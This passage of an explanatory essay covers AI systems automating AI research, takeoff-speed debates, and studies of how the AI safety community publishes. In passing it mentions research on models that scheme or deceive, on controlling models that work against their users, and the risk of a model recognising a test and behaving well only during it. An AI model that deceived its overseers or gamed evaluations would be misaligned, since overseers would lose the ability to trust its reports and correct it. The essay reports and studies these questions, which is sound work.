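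The most striking evidence is again self-reported. Anthropic said that in August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Yudkowsky had argued that Engelbart's project could not take off because the team produced so little of the progress it used. If AI systems do 26% of the work, making them 50% more productive would add 13% to total progress. But this assumes that a quarter of the work yields a quarter of the progress, and the tasks a company hands over first may well be the easier ones.

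The authors treat an explosion as uncertain, because hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns might slow or prevent it. GovAI adds that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome such frictions. This is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because they describe the loop as it was in 2025 and 2026, while GovAI describes what might happen once AI does all the research. Clark expects that soon, and in May he put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

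The authors want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require reports on how much research the companies have automated. They also propose limits on the pace of improvement and a way to stop dangerous experiments. Anthropic had already written in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, as Scientific American reported. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had called for evading regulation of AI research if nobody could prevent the regulation. Companies that ask for rules may also hope to shape them, but their request makes it harder to dismiss the concern as one confined to LessWrong.

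Most of these texts still appeared first on their authors' own sites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* was on Forethought's website in March 2025 and on a preprint server three months later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the work of Cunningham and colleagues as a July 2026 report from their own Elasticity Institute, two months before the September preprint. Self-publishing is still faster, but some of the evidence is now harder to check. A reader of "Facing the Singularity" could check most of the argument at home, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can count the company's merged code. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for data. They found no public figures, for instance, on how much a company spends on running AI as a researcher, so a referee could not check that spending either.

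### The expectations of 2012 and the record

The table compares several expectations that people had stated by 2012 with events up to early October 2026.

| | What people expected | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| How people build AI | Muehlhauser expected engineers to design a rational agent with explicit goals; Hanson thought brain emulation the likeliest route | Companies train large networks on data |
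| How AI improves AI | One program rewrites its own code | Many copies of a model help staff to build the next model |
| How many projects lead | Yudkowsky thought that one could leave all others behind; Hanson expected small leads | Several companies have models of similar ability |
| How fast gains come | Yudkowsky thought a takeoff within days or months quite possible; Goertzel expected gradual progress up to the human level | Gains have come over years, though at a rising pace |

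Almost everybody was wrong about how AI would be built. MIRI's mathematics suited a machine whose designers understood its reasoning, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The closest prediction came from the reader who told Muehlhauser and Salamon that people might build an opaque AI without understanding intelligence. The concern has largely shifted from writing down the wrong formula for an AI's goals to having no formula to inspect. Yudkowsky adapted his case to this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published with a commercial publisher in 2025. They argue that training is dangerous because engineers don't choose or understand the goals it produces.

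The image of one program editing itself is also out of date, though the idea behind it is not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, people, automated tests and hardware, and counts it as recursive if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. This loop looks much like the network of tools and builders that Hanson and Naam had in mind. They took such networks as evidence against an explosion, but that evidence is weaker now because AI is doing a growing part of the work that only people could do before.

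The evidence so far on the number of projects favours Hanson. Companies hire one another's staff, buy similar hardware and learn from one another's products, which are among the conditions he said would narrow a lead. That may change. The September paper warns that a small lead could become decisive if each advance in research speeds up the next, because the leading company would also improve fastest.

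The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. No AI went from harmless to overwhelming within days, and the public could watch language models improve for years. That counts against anyone who expected no useful warning, and supports Goertzel, who expected some. But a takeoff starts only at roughly human ability, and Anthropic says its models are still worse than people at choosing what to work on. Yudkowsky could cite Fermi's reactor, where the reaction could not sustain itself until the pile was large enough, although Fermi's team predicted which layer of bricks would be enough by measuring neutron activity as the pile grew. If Cunningham and colleagues are right about how to measure the loop, people may also be able to foresee a threshold in AI.

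The meaning of "the singularity" has also changed. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* used the term to mean the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. By that definition, the singularity could already have happened without machines surpassing human intelligence, and executives can announce an event that Vinge thought nobody could see beyond.

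Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma, had long been among the best-known defenders of a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 post on his blog, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, so the world will already be changing fast when the excellent one arrives. His expectation has held up better than most. In September 2026, when he announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit, he nevertheless warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

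## What studies of the community's publishing have found

When Vance and Muehlhauser argued about journals in 2012, they relied mostly on their own experience, because nobody had studied how people published on AI risk. Researchers began to do so about ten years later. They have counted posts and papers, sorted them by subject with the help of computers, and described how the community recruits members and awards prizes. Almost all their evidence comes from the 2020s, after a new team had rebuilt LessWrong and opened the Alignment Forum, so it is a poor guide to the site as it was in 2012.

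The table lists the strengths and limits that people have claimed for publishing this way, with the kind of support each claim has.

| Claim | Support from the 2020s | Support from around 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| It is fast | Publication dates | Publication dates |
| Anyone can read it | A matter of record, though the studies do not measure what outsiders gain | The same |
| It has room for unfashionable questions | Counts of topics, which fit the claim but have other explanations | Mostly testimony |
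| Readers correct errors in public | Numbers of comments, but not of errors found | Individual cases |
| It uses a private vocabulary | Quoted examples | Muehlhauser's analysis of one text, and readers' complaints |
| Readers defer to a few authors | Counts of who writes most, which do not measure deference | Survey answers that fit either deference or self-selection |
| It has weak links to existing literature | Indirect signs only | A few reference lists |
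| It has no independent gatekeeper | A matter of record, with partial exceptions | A matter of record |
| It has a selective readership | A survey of volunteers | Surveys of volunteers |

### Which questions reach refereed papers

For *Researching Alignment Research*, an early study of the field, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. A program sorted the texts into five clusters by similarity, without being given subjects to look for. Theory was more common on the forum and applied work on arXiv. About half the respondents to a separate survey that year called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*. The 2022 study is now mostly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT. Neither the forum nor arXiv has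 referees, so comparing them can't show what referees would accept.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed refereed work. They searched two large databases for papers on AI whose title, abstract or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following up references from eleven influential works. They read the candidates, kept 383 of 2,783, and sorted these by the kind of risk each addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The rarest of the eight kinds was undesirable behaviour, which includes the questions of whether an AI would let people correct it and what happens when an agent can modify its own code, the question Good's argument belongs with.

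Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than the prevention of human extinction, and that it continues a long tradition of safety engineering. The first claim is well supported. But they used "robust" as a search term, which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where many of the people most worried about extinction write. They acknowledged that a complete analysis would have to include the forums. Their result therefore describes refereed safety research, not the whole field.

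Silva and Oduro (2026) did a much larger count in *Whose Safety?* to find out whether safety research deals with racism, particularly harm to Black people. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,182 of them as AI safety. Only eight of these mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

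In the same data, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training it to behave as intended) account for 72% of the safety papers at conferences. Hardly any of the papers cover the subjects closest to the fears of the early web writers.

| Subject | Papers out of 2,182 |
|---|---|
| Models that scheme or deceive | 14 |
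| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Control of models that may be working against their users | 2 |
| Biological risk | 1 |
| **Total** | **28 (1.3%)** |

Silva and Oduro counted only accepted papers, so their count does not show whether referees turn such work away. Authors may never have submitted it. The conferences did accept papers on safety in general, 34 in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Testing whether referees are hostile to a subject would require comparing its acceptance rate with that of other subjects.

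The 1.3% also depends on how the categories divide the field. The model gave each paper one main subject, so a paper that uses interpretability to catch a deceptive model might count only as interpretability. Adding papers on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them), monitoring, and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave raises the total from 28 to 162, or 7.4%. Silva and Oduro checked their labels against a second language model, but the agreement rates they report in the body of their paper are for whether a paper belonged in the study and how it treated race and social harm, not for its subfield. They also left out journals and conference workshops, so the workshop paper on FairBot would not have counted even if it had appeared in those years, and neither would the journal articles by Chalmers, Hutter and Thorstad.

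Machine learning conferences may have published little of this kind of work more because of their methods than because of hostility. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, and only about 1% studied people. The subfield nearest to MIRI's mathematics had 37 papers in six years, and strategy and forecasting had six. An argument like Good's has no benchmark, so it does not fit easily into these conferences. Judging by the map by Kirchner and colleagues, the forums do have room for such work. This is evidence for one of the strengths that web writers claimed, but it applies only to the comparison with these conferences, since philosophy journals had published on the subject since 2010.

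Some of the community's sharpest critics make a similar complaint about refereed venues. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports their view that what people can say in mainstream computer science publications seems to depend on "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". Their questions were very different from Yudkowsky's, but they too thought that gatekeepers kept some subjects out. Their statement is testimony, like that of the web writers in 2012.

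### Speed and what it costs

Forums publish faster than journals. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped searching for papers on 1 November 2023, and their review is dated 2025. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers, of which 1,862 (85%) come from the conferences of 2024 and 2025. The two studies define safety differently, but a review that stopped in 2023 missed most of the recent literature. Refereeing accounts for only part of the delay, because reading hundreds of papers by hand also takes time.

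Kirchner and colleagues wrote that researchers in the field spread their ideas over several media to exchange them quickly, and that this makes the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. Their explanation is plausible, and they had just tried to collect the material themselves, but they did not measure how long newcomers take to learn their way around the field or compare them with newcomers elsewhere. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint about the institute's blog posts in 2011.

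Free access helps only people who know that a text exists and can understand it. A paywalled journal article may be easier for an academic to find than a free forum post, because databases like the two that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched list journal articles but generally not forum posts.

### A community that trains its own readers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, gives the fullest description of the community as a social group. It appeared in Burrell and Metcalf's special issue. The researchers examined four activities: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and community building through web forums and career advice. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared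 ways of producing knowledge.

They used an imaginary student to explain how this works. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Each step gives her friends, ideas and opportunities, and makes the next step more natural. By the end, one community has influenced both her beliefs about AI and her career. The Singularity Institute had recruited people in much the same way in 2009, when it invited LessWrong's readers to become fellows and write more posts.

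The description is useful, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong. Medical schools also recruit students, teach them a vocabulary and find them jobs, and we do not conclude from this that medicine is mistaken. Showing that the AI safety community is unusually closed would require comparing it with others, and Ahmed and colleagues said they would not explore parallel communities in depth. They did identify the influence of donors, which journals would not have changed, because donors affect which research gets done and referees see only the finished paper. In 2022, for example, the foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave large sums to organisations and projects in the community, before his company went bankrupt.

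Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the result as a separate intellectual ecosystem, whose members escaped the burdens of academic life and perhaps lost some of its strengths. This is a journalist's judgement, and nobody has measured any such loss.

#### Do readers defer to a few authors?

In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, their version for the forum, Kirchner and colleagues named six researchers with more than sixty articles each. Most had written far fewer. This imbalance is not evidence of deference, because output is uneven in most sciences and a prolific author may also be the one readers criticise most.

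The voting system is a better reason for concern. Votes from LessWrong members with more karma now count for more, so people whom earlier readers liked have more influence over what later readers see. This could improve the site if karma measures good judgement, or entrench shared mistakes if it measures agreement. None of the studies tests which it measures. A study could do so by showing readers the same argument under a famous name and under an unknown one, and comparing the scores.

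*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study of people in the field, asked participants to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. This request suggests that the interviewer expected deference to be a problem, but it does not show how common deference was.

#### Who reads and who checks

LessWrong's readers changed little between 2011 and 2023. In a 2023 survey with 558 respondents, 89.3% had been assigned male at birth and the median age was 29, both close to the 2011 figures. More than half worked in computing. Both samples consist of volunteers, but similar results twelve years apart are better evidence than either survey alone.

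LessWrong's moderators now read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and the Alignment Forum lets only approved members post directly. Both checks are less independent than a journal's, because the people who decide belong to the same community as the authors. Journal referees often know their authors' field well and may share its assumptions, but an editor can choose a referee from outside it.

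### Private vocabulary and missing references

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study that researchers posted on LessWrong, provides the best recent evidence on vocabulary. They collected 901 posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from November 2021 to November 2023. After reading a sample closely, they distinguished between posts on abstract risk from future machines that act on their own and posts on tangible risk from people misusing existing models, for example to make weapons.

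One study's example of abstract risk is a post that asks readers to imagine sampling a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length. The post's author assumed readers would understand such terms. A policymaker could not follow the passage, though a mathematician probably could. The researchers picked the post because it was vivid, so it shows that such writing exists but not how common it is.

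None of these studies traces citations between forum posts and refereed papers. Such a study would be difficult, because authors cite posts inconsistently and often rewrite a post as a paper before anyone cites it. It would also be the most direct test of Muehlhauser's claim that academics could not build on work outside the journals. The evidence so far consists of individual cases such as FairBot, and it is skewed toward successes because people remember those and nobody keeps a list of good posts that academics never found.

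The choice of search terms is an indirect sign that vocabulary can separate two literatures. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would have missed even a peer-reviewed article about "Friendly AI" or the "intelligence explosion" unless it also used a word such as "safety" or "alignment".

### Can comments replace referees?

The 901 posts received 12,768 comments from 1,622 people, an average of about fourteen per post. Few journal articles get that many comments from referees. But the number varied widely between posts, and a comment can be anything from a detailed refutation to a thank-you.

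A LessWrong member posted the abstract and introduction of the article by Ahmed and colleagues, which is about the community that reads the site. The post drew three comments. The first commenter found the text hard to get through and could not see its main point. The member who had shared it replied that it was somebody else's paper, and the third comment suggested formatting abstracts better. Nobody discussed whether the article's claims were true. One page is weak evidence, but it shows that an open comment section does not guarantee criticism of an argument, even from readers who know the subject first-hand.

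*From Paperclips to Bombs* reports as its main result that LessWrong's writers turned towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. By the simplest measure, the share of posts about such risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The researchers classified posts with a program that compared each one with 32 example sentences for each kind of risk, and the program agreed with human readers on 85% of a sample of forty. One of the sentences for tangible risk was about people getting around ChatGPT's safety rules. Nobody could have mentioned ChatGPT before its release, so later posts may have looked more "tangible" simply because they contained the name. The shift may still be real, since it would be surprising if the writers had ignored ChatGPT's release, but a referee could have asked the researchers to repeat the analysis without the sentence about ChatGPT.

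The group also concluded that the authors do not form two camps, because 94% of them had written posts of both kinds when uncertain classifications were counted. But 454 authors wrote the 901 posts, an average of about two each, so if 94% had written both kinds, hardly any could have written a third post. The percentage therefore seems to exclude some authors, perhaps those with only one post.

Authors can also find their own mistakes without a referee. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that their data showed fewer preprints in recent years, discovered that the decline was spurious, and corrected the dataset they published.

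#### The case for the forums

People who have left universities to write on the forums usually make three points. Anyone can read a forum comment and judge whether the author answered it, whereas referees' reports are private. Criticism is also easier on a forum, since someone who finds one flaw in a journal article may have to write a whole paper about it and offend senior colleagues for little credit. Finally, comments can be harsh and technically detailed, like titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* forecasters' models.

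They can also point out that refereeing is unreliable. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. The experiment shows that acceptance is partly luck, but not that refereeing fails to improve papers. LessWrong has no equivalent measurement of how consistent its votes are.

#### The case for referees

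A participant in *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an EA Forum discussion, says that Thorstad has defended academic publishing for its rigour and scrutiny and warned against relying too much on blogs and forums. Thorstad also writes a blog, so he evidently sees a use for both. Supporters of peer review add that authors who skip it have a reason to oversell their results, because readers notice bold claims before careful ones. They also argue that anyone can still comment on a paper after it has been refereed.

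Forums and refereeing suit different kinds of text, so there is no need to choose between them. A forum can be enough for a proof, if competent readers take the time to check it. Refereeing matters more for a text that few people would otherwise read closely, or one that makes claims about several fields, since an editor can find a referee who knows each field. Most writing on the intelligence explosion draws on economics, computer science and the study of evolution, and a reader who knows one of these may wrongly assume that somebody else has checked the rest.

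Researchers could compare the two systems properly by putting known errors into a set of manuscripts, sending half to referees, posting the other half on a forum, and counting the errors each group finds. Nothing like this was done in any of the studies. Researchers would have to tell the readers about the planted errors afterwards, and a forum's members might not forgive them.

### A proposed code for the field

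*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed rules that would apply whether or not a text appears in a journal. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance, while a safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even in the worst case. Navaie argued that this requires stronger evidence, and that the standard of evidence should rise as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

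If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A million uses could still produce nearly 3,000 failures. The evidence is even weaker if the model can recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Navaie's code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Conferences, funders and laboratories could use the code to score research. It also sets graded levels of disclosure for findings that are dangerous or commercially secret, and a procedure for resolving disputes about dangerous information. LessWrong had no such procedure when Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post.

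Navaie examined ten published alignment papers to see how far researchers already meet such standards. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Navaie took this as proof that the practice cannot be common.

This evidence is limited because Navaie coded the papers alone and covered only ten. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random ten would still include none about 6% of the time. Other researchers also usually replicate a result after it is published, when the original paper can no longer cite them. Navaie presented the ten papers as a pilot and is preparing a study of at least thirty with a second coder. That study will also need to look for later replications, including any on the forums.

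In a separate trial on eight papers, the scoring was fairly consistent, which shows that people can apply the code but not that papers with higher scores are more often right. It may also be hard to get any laboratory to adopt the code first, because one that discloses more than its competitors exposes itself to criticism that they avoid. Navaie discussed institutional ways around this problem.

The code suits experiments such as tests of a model, which a second team can repeat, better than arguments about an intelligence explosion that has not happened. It could have required a book like "Facing the Singularity" to state a probability for each step of its argument and explain what would change it.
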